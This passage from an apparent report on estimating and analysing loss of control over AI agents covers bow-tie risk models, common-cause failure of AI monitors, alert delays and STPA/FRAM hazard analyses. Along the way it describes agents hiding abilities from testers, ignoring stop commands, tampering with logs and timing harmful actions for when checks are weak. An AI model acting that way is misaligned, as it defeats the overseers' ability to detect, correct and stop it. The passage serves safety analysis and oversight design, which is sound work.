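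An event tree runs forwards from an event to its possible consequences. Once the folder is public, an alert may go off (80%), and an engineer who gets the alert may close the folder before anybody finds it (70%). The chance of both is 56%. In the other 44% of cases the folder stays open until Monday, and if a stranger finds it in a quarter of those, customer records leak in 11% of all cases. Multiplying this 11% by the 3.0% chance of a public folder gives a leak on about one weekend in 300. These figures are invented, but a company could measure several of them.

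A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at the unwanted event, which engineers call the top event. The threats that could cause it are on the left, and its consequences are on the right. Safeguards on the left, such as the rule against public folders, prevent the event, and those on the right, such as the alert, limit the damage. The diagram makes it easy to see when a company has, for example, four safeguards before the event and none after it.

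Carlucci and colleagues rejected all three diagrams. They argue that these methods trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, whereas people may lose control gradually through interactions between parts that are each working properly. The weekend leak partly supports this argument. An analyst can easily draw its fault tree afterwards, but no single part had failed. The agent had permission to create the folder, the cloud service carried out the agent's instructions, and the engineers had gone home as usual.

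### A simulation built on borrowed estimates

A preprint published in June 2026, without peer review, uses a bow-tie to estimate the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The bow-tie has six threats on the left, each with two or three safeguards, and six consequences on the right, from infrastructure collapse to extinction. The researchers drew their inputs from expert surveys, books, reports and online discussions, and gave each input a low, a most likely and a high value. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picked a random value for every input from its range and calculated the result, 1,000 times. The median probability of losing control was 12.8%, and 90% of the results lay between 11.3% and 14.4%.

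Readers can reproduce the central result by hand from the most likely values alone, by multiplying each threat's starting probability by the failure rates of its safeguards.

| Threat | Starting probability | Failure rates of the safeguards | Chance of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
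| AI pretends to share its developers' goals | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats the shutdown mechanism | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

The last column adds up to 12.4% before rounding. The simulation gives a slightly higher figure because some of the input ranges extend further upwards than downwards, so it barely changes the central estimate, which depends on the numbers in the table.

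Some of those numbers are poorly supported. The researchers note that they inferred many of them because they found no direct figure in the source. They set the failure rate of alignment techniques at 45%, citing Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise among other sources. He was estimating the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, not how often a technique fails. They also cite him for a figure of about 65% for AI resisting shutdown, but the two 65% estimates in his chain are for whether APS systems become feasible and whether they do more than $1 trillion of damage.

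The narrow range is also misleading. The simulation draws each of the 23 inputs on the left of the bow-tie independently, so a high value for one usually cancels out a low value for another. But if the experts were too optimistic about one safeguard, they were probably too optimistic about others. The result is 4% with every input at its low value and 30% with every input at its high value. When the researchers' sensitivity test set only the six starting probabilities to their low or high values, the result was 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the 90% range. The narrow range mainly reflects the assumption that the experts' errors are unrelated, although the researchers describe it as a sign of robustness.

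They also note that their result agrees with published expert estimates, but this is to be expected because they took their inputs from many of the same experts.

The preprint's most reassuring result appears to be a mistake. It gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if humans lose control, and concludes that safeguards would usually limit the harm. But its formula has already multiplied the score by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could occur together. The score is low mostly because the researchers think loss of control is unlikely, so it is weak evidence of how severe the harm would be.

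Simulation can still help identify which inputs affect the result most. In this model, the starting probabilities had the largest effect, followed by alignment techniques, which moved the result by about a tenth in either direction. This ranking might help a funder decide what to study next, but simulation can't make up for missing evidence about the inputs.

### When safeguards fail together

The preprint's model also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Safeguards that share a weakness can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This can make a system far less safe than multiplying the probabilities suggests.

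Suppose the billing company uses one AI model to watch the agent's actions and another to review the files it changes. Each misses 10% of harmful changes. If the misses are independent, both models miss 1% of the changes. Now suppose that both are versions of the same model, and that 5% of harmful changes are of a kind that neither can recognise. Each still misses 10% overall, so its miss rate $r$ on the remaining 95% of changes must satisfy

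$$0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.053$. The chance that both miss a harmful change is then

$$0.05 + 0.95r^2 \approx 0.053,$$

or about 5.3%, more than five times the first answer. Tests of each model on its own would give the same 10% in both cases and so would not reveal the difference.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a shared cause defeats them 5% of the time |
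|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The third safeguard hardly helps, although it seems to make the system ten times safer. Improving both models on the changes they can recognise, by halving $r$, would only lower the joint failure rate from 5.3% to 5.1%, while halving the shared blind spot would lower it to 2.8%. The company would do better to replace one of the models with something that works differently, such as a fixed rule against public folders.

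A company can look for shared weaknesses by testing its safeguards together. With 200 harmful changes planted in practice runs, it should expect about two to get past both models if the models fail independently, and ten or eleven under the assumptions in the example above. The test would reveal only weaknesses that the planted changes trigger, so it could miss one that appears only in real use, such as both models relying on a log that the agent can edit.

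### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI build such estimates more carefully. The last column of this table shows one way to try adapting their method from cyberattacks to loss of control.

| Step | In the cyberattack models | For agents that escape oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combinations of attacker, target and type of attack | Combinations of job, system and way of going unnoticed |
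| 2. Break each scenario into quantities | Attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success at each stage, damage | Agents, runs per agent, chance of a harmful act that nobody stops in time, damage |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Incident records, case studies and expert review | No equivalent |
| 4. Choose indicators of what AI changes | Scores on hacking tests | Tests of what agents tend to do as well as what they can do |
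| 5. Ask experts how the indicators affect each quantity | Cybersecurity experts with many past attacks to draw on | Experts with few past cases, none of them catastrophic |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Simulation | Simulation |

In the second step, the expected damage per year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. If 20 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $10 million. If AI lets each group make 15 attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $24 million. Separating the quantities shows that part of the increase comes from more attempts and the rest from a higher success rate, which defenders may need different measures to address.

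The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists when data are scarce. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). The experts first make their estimates alone, so that nobody just follows the most confident person. They then discuss their reasons, with skilled forecasters questioning them, and make a second set of estimates, which the analysts combine.

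For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. For example, an expert might say that a criminal group using a certain model would have a 30% chance of breaking into a small company's network, with a plausible range of 10% to 60%, and that she is 80% sure of that range. The analysts fit a probability curve to each estimate. They ask for estimates at about five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest test task that a model can reliably solve. When a better model comes out, they can then update the risk without consulting the experts again.

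In each round, the simulation takes all its values from one expert. A pessimist's high estimates therefore aren't offset by an optimist's low ones, as they could be if each value came from a different person. This avoids part of the problem with the bow-tie preprint. However, the three-point estimates describe uncertainty about averages, not the full spread of possible outcomes, so Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. Many loss-of-control scenarios involve this kind of risk.

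They also ran a small check on whether reviewers were paying attention. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having secretly replaced three with false figures and false reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person, in a field with plenty of real cases. It's unclear whether anybody could spot a false figure for the chance that an agent resists shutdown.

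*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine attack scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts estimated the others. The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable. The language models gave probabilities close to the human ones but predicted smaller increases in the quantities, with narrower uncertainty ranges. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues nevertheless advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

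Shared causes are a weak point in this method too. A model can represent a known one, such as an attacker's skill, as a single factor that affects several steps. When the cause is harder to identify, statistical tools can link the estimates, but Murray and colleagues left these out to keep the model simple. They describe one shared cause that could outweigh everything else. The tests may underestimate what the AI can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the AI deliberately performed badly, and every estimate based on them would then be too low. This possibility is especially serious for loss of control, since an AI that hides its abilities from testers is also one of the dangers the model is meant to measure.

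### The dispute over putting numbers on loss of control

Carlucci and colleagues think this approach does not work for loss of control. For cyberattacks, analysts can divide an attack into standard stages using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimate the probability of each stage from decades of records. There is no agreed list of stages for loss of control, so one analyst could divide a scenario into four steps and another could divide it into nine. The discussion of Carlsmith's premises shows how much that choice might affect the answer.

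The record also contains no catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and this absence is weak evidence that the risk is low. If capable agents had been in use for three years without a catastrophe, and each year carried the same risk, the record would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual risk anywhere from practically zero to 63%. Because agents and their permissions change every few months, the record is even weaker evidence about the current risk than this calculation implies.

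The third objection concerns propensity. A test may show that an agent can disable a monitor, but the second step of SaferAI's method requires an estimate of how often it would try in ordinary work. Carlucci and colleagues consider tests of propensity too immature to provide that estimate.

SaferAI's researchers accept much of this uncertainty but draw a different conclusion. They argue that a safety team learns more by predicting a tenfold increase in damage than by calling a risk "significant", because the prediction can be checked and found wrong, while the word gives people almost nothing to check. Numbers also let regulators enforce quantitative limits, which they can't do if companies describe risks only in words. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000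 years of continuous flying.

SaferAI also relies on the history of nuclear power. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulator rejected part of it in 1979. But the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island later in 1979 began with such faults. This history is a good reason to attempt similar estimates for AI, but a weaker reason to trust the results. Engineers can test how each part of a reactor fails separately, and the parts don't behave differently during a test, as an AI agent might.

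On an online forum, a critic asked SaferAI's researchers whether their method was any better than showing experts an AI model and asking how much damage it would cause. The critic thought that experts who agree on narrow questions but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that an analyst who chooses the structure for them hides that disagreement. The researchers replied that narrow questions make it more likely that all the experts have the same scenario in mind, and that a single total would not show which safeguards to improve. But they conceded that they didn't know whether the accuracy gained by asking narrow questions outweighed the errors introduced by combining the answers. They also acknowledged that they had not checked the models against real incidents, and that they had treated the quantities as independent and assumed defenders would not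 respond as attacks increased. They said they would like to collect both kinds of estimate and compare them.

The two sides are closer than their papers suggest. Jakub Kryś, who co-wrote the critical paper with three others, works at SaferAI and also contributed to the cyberattack models. SaferAI had announced plans to extend its method to loss of control, but its researchers said in the same discussion that they were pursuing a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk.

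A limit on risk is only useful if the risk can be estimated precisely enough to compare with it. Suppose a regulator allows a 1% annual chance of a serious loss of oversight, and a developer's model gives 0.3%, with a plausible range from 0.01% to 8%. Neither the developer nor the regulator can show whether the limit is met. The model might still show that adding a weekend alert would halve the risk, if the uncertain steps have the same probabilities with and without the alert and so cancel out of the comparison.

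Touzet and colleagues found that the five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, use probabilities but, for some unacceptable events, also require guarantees that do not depend on an estimate. They want the same for AI, but observe that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about the behaviour of models whose inner workings they don't understand. Guarantees about the agent's surroundings are easier to give. The billing company, for example, could have used a cloud account in which no human or AI could make a folder public, even though it could not have proved that its agent would never try to publish customer records.

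## Hazard analysis of the people and institutions that oversee agents

A fault tree traces an accident back to something that failed, but nothing failed at the billing company. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, developed a way of analysing accidents like this. In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she treats safety as a problem of control and argues that accidents happen because nobody kept a process within safe limits, whether or not any part of it broke. Analysts have begun to apply this approach to the people who supervise AI agents, and to the companies and governments above them.

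### Safety as control

In Leveson's scheme, a controller is anyone or anything that has to keep a process within limits, such as an engineer, a monitoring program or a government department. Sourbut's essay *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), named after Leveson's book, lists sensing, understanding, deciding and acting as the abilities a controller needs. Over the weekend of the leak, the billing company was able to act but not to sense, understand or decide.

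| What a controller needs | What the billing company had |
|---|---|
| Feedback about the process | A summary and a list of changed files, on Monday |
| A correct picture of the process | A belief that the agent was only moving a database |
| A way to decide | Nobody on duty |
| A means to act | A stop command that worked |

If the company had tested its stop command on Thursday, the test would have succeeded, but the engineers would have learned almost nothing about how safe the weekend would be.

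Leveson's method for finding such weaknesses in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps. Analysts first list the losses that an organisation will not accept, such as strangers obtaining customer records. They also list the hazards, which are dangerous states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. One hazard at the billing company was that the agent had more permissions than its task required. Analysts reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that the agent must have only the permissions its task requires.

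In the second step, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. They then ask how each instruction in the diagram could be unsafe in some situation. STPA includes four ways this can happen, which the stop command can illustrate.

| How an instruction can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is necessary. | The folder becomes public and nobody stops the agent. |
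| Somebody gives it when it does harm. | An engineer stops the agent halfway through moving a table, which leaves the records split between two databases. |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | An engineer stops the agent after a stranger has downloaded the records. |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long. | An engineer pauses the agent on Saturday, then lets it resume before anyone has removed its permission to publish folders. |

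The last step is to work out how each unsafe instruction could arise. A controller may decide badly despite having good information, or its information may be late, missing or false. STPA also covers correct instructions that never arrive, or that arrive but don't have the expected effect. For example, an engineer might stop the agent on Saturday night, but a copying program the agent had started might keep running.

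STPA would probably have exposed the public folder without anyone having to imagine a failing test, because moving a billing system does not require public folders. That is easy to claim in hindsight, but there is a little evidence from another case. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, reports that a 2025 study by Simon Mylius applied STPA to a coding agent and found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

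### Who is responsible for each control

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that an AI developer uses on its own software. They chose this setting because such an agent can change the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test its successors. They based their hypothetical developer on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on legislation, and on research into controlling AI. They gave it substantial safeguards, including AI programs that monitor the agent, human review of its code, restricted environments and channels for reporting concerns, and asked what could still go wrong.

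Carlucci and colleagues began with the developers' published plans for overseeing their models. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks whether a plan for a system makes sense before anyone examines the system. Engineers normally apply it to a document that describes how the system will operate and who will control it. AI developers don't publish such a document, so the team wrote one from public sources. The team broke it down into 21 control relationships, checked each for a controller, an action, a process and a source of feedback, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

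The public sources contain plenty of detail about monitoring, access restrictions and code review, but much less about who sets the rules. For four important tasks, Carlucci and colleagues could not find a named person or team responsible:

- deciding what sensitive resources the model may access, and keeping that policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and preparing quarterly summaries
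- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a safer one, when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Someone inside each company may well do all four. But California law requires the assessments and summaries, so outsiders might reasonably expect to be able to check who is responsible for them.

A similar gap affects the rules behind automatic safeguards. The developers describe a mechanism that allows an agent to run commands on an approved list, but they do not say who maintains the list. If the list contains 20 commands at the start of January and engineers add one a week, it will contain about 46 by the end of June. A reviewer who judged each addition separately might find every one reasonable without ever checking whether the list as a whole was still reasonable.

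Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named official can expand a model's use, by authorising temporary use before an audit is complete, while nobody has matching authority to reduce it. However, their own list of controls gives the same official power to restrict the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that nobody is publicly responsible for pulling back a model already in use.

These findings concern what outsiders can verify. In a second pass, STECA compares each requirement of the plan with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and labels it met, violated or unknown. An "unknown" gives an auditor a specific question to ask the company, but it is not evidence that the company has failed.

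### The stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the developer to a safety team, a software engineer, the agent and the company's code. People control the agent, which is also a controller because it changes the code. The analysis lists 22 ways in which seven kinds of instruction or action could be unsafe. In one, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful.

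Oversight can fail even when all the equipment works. The team may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the alert may sit in a queue or get lost among routine messages. Other automated systems may also have picked up the agent's work by the time the stop command arrives, so stopping the agent no longer stops the harm.

If an agent takes $v$ actions a minute and people respond after $d$ minutes, the number of actions it takes in the meantime is

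$$N = v \times d.$$

Carlucci and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, its monitoring alerts take 30 minutes to reach a person after an interaction ends. Assuming an agent takes 60 actions a minute, it would take 1,800 actions in that time and another 900 during a 15-minute discussion of how to respond. If an interaction means a whole ten-hour session, a harmful action in the first minute could wait ten and a half hours for review, while the agent took almost 38,000 more. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that happens after a session, so a reviewer may accept the agent's code before seeing the monitoring results.

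Whether an alert arrives before the harm can matter more than how many actions the agent takes first. The billing agent averaged roughly one action a minute, so an alert with a 30-minute delay would have arrived after about 30 actions. That would still have been Saturday night, before the stranger found the folder on Sunday. An alert with the same delay would come too late to stop an agent from deleting the only copy of a database in one action.

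Carlucci and colleagues therefore require detection and intervention to be faster than any action that matters for safety. Otherwise, the company must slow the agent down or hold its output until somebody has checked it. Limiting a fast agent to 100 actions during a 30-minute delay would allow it only about three a minute, which would make it far less useful. Holding back only the actions that are hard to undo often reduces its usefulness less. At the billing company, the agent could have continued moving tables while its request to publish a folder waited for an engineer.

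To explain the 22 unsafe actions, the researchers had a language model write loss scenarios, which they then checked. The model produced about 250, too many and too specific to be useful for such a simple control structure. A separate instance of the model sorted them into about 30 general types, though the published list has 35. In 19 of the 35, a controller makes the wrong decision, for instance because each team assumes that another is watching. In the other 16, the controller decides correctly but the decision doesn't have the intended effect. The split depends on how the model wrote and grouped the scenarios, so it doesn't show which kind is more common in practice.

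The shorter list is easier to use but omits some detail that engineers need. "Feedback missing or delayed" could describe a broken alert, a full inbox or a supervisor on holiday, and each needs a different remedy. A company could use the general types to check that it had covered everything, then return to specific scenarios to design its safeguards.

### How ordinary work weakens the checks

Checks can also weaken while every decision looks sensible. To study this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which models work as a set of activities that depend on each other's results. How carefully people do each activity varies. For example, a developer may write a precise task description one day and a vague one another day. Analysts use FRAM to look for harm that could arise when several activities are at the careless end of their normal range at once.

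The hazard analysis identified four patterns. One arises because the same policies govern the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors. Pressure to work faster can loosen these policies for all four at once, as people grant exceptions and remove alerts that have only ever been false alarms. Suppose that developer approval, code review and monitoring each miss 10% of harmful changes, independently of one another, so that 0.1% get past all three. If each comes to miss 20%, then 0.8% get past all three. The overall risk is eight times higher, but each team would see only that its own error rate had doubled.

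A gap in oversight can also open suddenly, when a company adopts a new model but keeps alerts and review rules designed for the old one. The alerts might be set to detect clumsy mistakes that the new model no longer makes, and miss subtler ones. This is easier to guard against than slow drift, because the company knows the date of the change and can require new tests before it.

People may gradually come to judge an agent by standards set by its own work. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, then reads them as background for its next task. If it wrongly assumes that test data can be kept in a public folder, it may write a test that expects the folder to be public. A few months later, an engineer who makes the folder private sees the test fail and assumes that the change was a mistake.

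In the last pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code. The explanation suggests what to look for, so the reviewer tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of asking what else it does. Carlucci and colleagues think this affects careful reviewers too, so giving them more time would not be enough. A company could ask some reviewers to write down what the code does before they see the explanation, and compare the results.

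The team did not need to assume a hostile agent for any of this, but they have not shown that any of the four patterns occurs at a real developer. Evidence from Claude Code users is mixed for the first pattern, since experienced users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt the agent more often.

### A checklist of causes

Carlucci and colleagues analysed one kind of organisation, while Barrett and colleagues compiled a list of causes of control failure that analysts could use for many systems. Their basic model has a human controller, a system that contains AI, and separate channels for commands and feedback. For each part, they ask how the nature of AI could make control fail.

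Oversight can fail because a controller knows what to do but does not do it. A company may be unwilling to switch off an AI system because its revenue, or a public service, depends on it. A government may relax a rule after a year without accidents, although the year may have been lucky. Oversight can also fail because controllers misjudge the AI. They may overestimate or underestimate what it can do, or believe that it shares their goals because it behaved well in tests.

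The list also includes an AI system that disobeys for a good reason. Suppose the billing agent ignored a stop command because stopping then would corrupt customer records. The customers might be better off, but the engineers would have learned that their command works only when the agent agrees with it. They could not rely on it the next time, when the agent might be wrong.

To try out the list, Barrett and colleagues imagined an intelligence agency that uses an agent to look for bomb threats in suspects' chats. Human operators check samples of the conversations it flags and of those it doesn't. An operator who wants the agent to catch more threats adds a new keyword to its instructions. The agent adjusts its behaviour in an unexpected way and becomes less accurate overall. The operators misunderstand how the agent responds to commands, even though nobody failed to act and the command arrived.

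Barrett and colleagues also use Leveson's work to explain why control often weakens before anything goes wrong. People become complacent, or their understanding of a system goes out of date, and several weaknesses build up until an event exposes them together. Leveson warns against responding only to the event. If the billing company banned public folders and changed nothing else, its agents would still work unsupervised every weekend. Regular audits, and a review whenever a system changes, could find such weaknesses earlier.

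The checklist covers only systems in operation, and leaves out groups of agents and AI systems that act as controllers. It therefore excludes much of what happens inside Carlucci and colleagues' imaginary developer, where one AI program monitors another. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for a superintelligent system. They suggest that if no workable control structure existed for such a system, the analysis might at least show its designers that they should not build it.

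### What the analysts could not observe

Both teams had to use a lot of judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. The two papers, which share one researcher, Sean Fillingham, differ in a small way that illustrates this. Barrett and colleagues include an instruction that ends too soon: operators take an agent out of use, wrongly conclude that it is safe and reinstate it. Carlucci and colleagues list no unsafe action of this type for any of their seven instructions, although a safety team could make the same mistake. Having two teams analyse the same system separately would be an easy way to find such omissions.

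Public documents are especially limiting for FRAM, which studies how people actually work. A published policy may require a human to review every change, but it won't show that a reviewer had 60 changes to read on a Friday afternoon. Carlucci and colleagues recommend collecting figures such as the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of the figures could help an attacker.

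Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their findings by likelihood or severity, for much the same reasons they reject numerical estimates of loss of control. This is honest, but it leaves a company with 35 types of scenario and no guidance about which to deal with first. The company's own incident records might help with common problems such as slow alerts, but would be less help with rare ones.

The assumption that nobody is working against the safeguards matters most for FRAM, because FRAM treats variation as the result of people and machines doing their best. If three checks are each weak 10% of the time, independently, all three are weak together for about nine hours a year. An agent that makes mistakes at random would seldom make one in those hours, but an agent that wanted to cause harm and could tell when the checks were weak might wait for them. FRAM could still help the company find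 the weak hours, but its account of ordinary variation would badly underestimate the danger. STPA is more flexible here. Carlucci and colleagues' list includes false feedback and an agent that acts quickly when it detects that somebody is about to stop it.

### When AI acts on its overseers

The engineers who supervise an agent answer to managers, who answer to boards, regulators, courts and ultimately the public. Sourbut, who modelled loss-of-control risk at the UK government's AI safety institute in 2024, advises analysts to "think up the chain" and ask at each level whether the people in charge can still sense, understand, decide and act. For example, a regulator might receive good reports but have too few staff to understand them, or a company board might understand the danger but be unable to reverse a deployment.

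Regulators face much longer delays. Leveson notes that standards can take years to develop or change. If a rule took two years to write and the length of task that agents could handle doubled every four months, agents would handle tasks 64 times as long by the time the rule took effect. A rule that named a particular level of capability would be out of date, but one that required companies to detect problems before harm occurred might still be useful.

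Sourbut argues that AI can affect every level of its own oversight, either because somebody directs it to or because it pursues a goal of its own. Most hazardous technologies cannot influence the people who regulate them. AI could be used to spread propaganda, lobby against regulation or tamper with the logs that developers rely on. Weaker oversight would then make the next failure more likely. Automating AI research could also weaken oversight without any such intent. If a company replaced a research team of 50 people with five people and many agents, 45 fewer people could notice a problem, object to a decision or speak to a journalist.

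Sourbut presents these feedback loops as possibilities and does not estimate how strong they are. The loops could also strengthen oversight, if AI helps regulators analyse evidence, trace the source of harmful actions or anticipate new risks. The effect of automating research would depend partly on whether the company gave the remaining five people good tools for checking the agents' work, as well as for producing more of it.

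### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive, and a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders.

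AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Companies that replaced workers with cheaper AI would outcompete those that didn't, and people would lose wages as well as the ability to strike. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so much of the economy now consists of people working to supply other people. Governments that taxed AI companies instead of workers might come to resemble states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. An automated police force would have no officers who might refuse an order.

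In Leveson's terms, the public might still have good information and clear preferences but lose the means to act on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be comfortable, even rich, while AI systems make most of the important decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get necessities because AI makes more profitable use of land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice, because economic growth and living standards could look healthy.

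Attempts to fix one system may put more strain on another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would protect people from poverty but make them dependent on the government just when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, then use that influence to become richer.

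The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual path. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), she expects smaller harms, including manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, to accumulate and wear down society's ability to recover. A further shock could then start an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a path that requires no final shock, because institutions could keep functioning while serving people less and less. Chin uses "gradual loss of control" for both, because his definition refers to a critical event but his example concerns the displacement of human labour. The distinction affects what governments should monitor. Emergency reserves and backup systems could help society survive a shock but would do little to preserve voters' influence.

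These accounts cover much more than losing oversight of a particular agent, because people could lose control even if every agent followed its instructions perfectly and its operators could stop it at any time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change with figures such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Economists could start collecting some of these figures now, but no one yet knows what level would indicate that people were losing control.

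### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops make the problem worse, but he thinks real societies would also produce feedback that slowed it down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow if AI displaces skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to take different paths, since the European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better than the United States.

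Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people might notice the danger, but argue that the usual means of resistance would become less effective. Strikes would lose force if employers no longer needed the strikers, and protests would be less of a threat to a government that could use AI to predict and suppress them. Countries that adopted AI slowly would also face economic and military pressure from those that adopted it faster.

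This is quite a good reply to the historical examples. Jedlička notes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the screenwriters went on strike before studios could replace them with AI. But it depends on the assumption that resistance comes late. People who objected while companies and governments still depended on them could use that leverage to secure lasting protections, such as a legal right to a human decision or limits on automated policing. So the disagreement is partly about whether people would act before they lost that leverage. Resistance wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, since Jedlička warns that conflict over AI could itself become a major source of disruption.

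### Living in a state of vulnerability

Some of these dangers may build up before anybody suffers serious harm. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls the result a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one highly advanced AI system has, or could obtain for itself, enough capability, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause one of the two more serious degrees of loss of control. The trigger might be a conflict between the system's goals and human intentions, or an ordinary malfunction. This state resembles a hazard in STPA, which is also a dangerous condition that can exist before an accident.

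People could create a state of vulnerability deliberately, by giving capable systems wide access to power grids, military equipment or AI research because the benefits seemed worth the risk. An AI system could also create it by extending its own access. Apollo Research thinks both could happen together, and that economic and strategic pressure will probably bring society into this state eventually unless people manage that pressure carefully. It recommends restricting what AI systems can reach and do to avoid or delay this state and, if that fails, using several layers of safeguards and emergency plans that people can carry out quickly.

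The *Playbook* describes loss of control as "suspended" when a society is vulnerable but nothing has happened. It argues that this condition is unstable because every new model, use or permission is another chance to trigger loss of control, which would eventually occur without successful countermeasures. That conclusion depends on how the annual chance of a trigger changes. If that chance stayed at 2%, the chance of at least one trigger over 30 years would be 45%. If better safeguards halved the annual chance each year, starting from 2%, the total would never rise above about 4%, however long the condition lasted. A society that already depends on such systems therefore needs the annual risk to be low and to keep falling, even as the systems gain new abilities and permissions.

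## Experiments that test parts of a scenario

Hazard analysis can list ways oversight might fail, but it can't show how often an agent would misbehave under the relevant conditions. Experimenters can set up some of those conditions and count how often the agent misbehaves, but they can't do this for a whole scenario that ends in severe loss of control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, point out that people could fully observe the real event only after failing to contain it. To test realistically whether an agent could survive outside its developer's control, somebody would have to release one.

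Experimenters therefore test single steps of a scenario in closed, simulated environments. For the weekend leak, they could check whether an agent makes a folder public to get a failing test to pass, and separately whether a monitoring program detects this. Each result could replace a guess in a chain of probabilities if the test conditions resemble those at the company.

### Agents that lose their instructions

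A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a long job exceeds that limit, the software that runs the agent replaces the older part with a summary. The summary usually keeps the goal and the progress so far, but it may leave out what the agent must not do. If the billing company had told its agent on Thursday never to change who could read a folder, by Saturday the agent might have been working from a summary that mentioned only the database and the failing test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 sets of safety tests and found none that covered this problem.

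In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents for loss of control at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. They count a run as loss of control if the agent takes an action that its operator has not authorised and the action changes something outside the agent before any safeguard stops it. Considering a forbidden action, or trying one that the system blocks, does not count. The definition is broad enough to include deleting three emails without permission.

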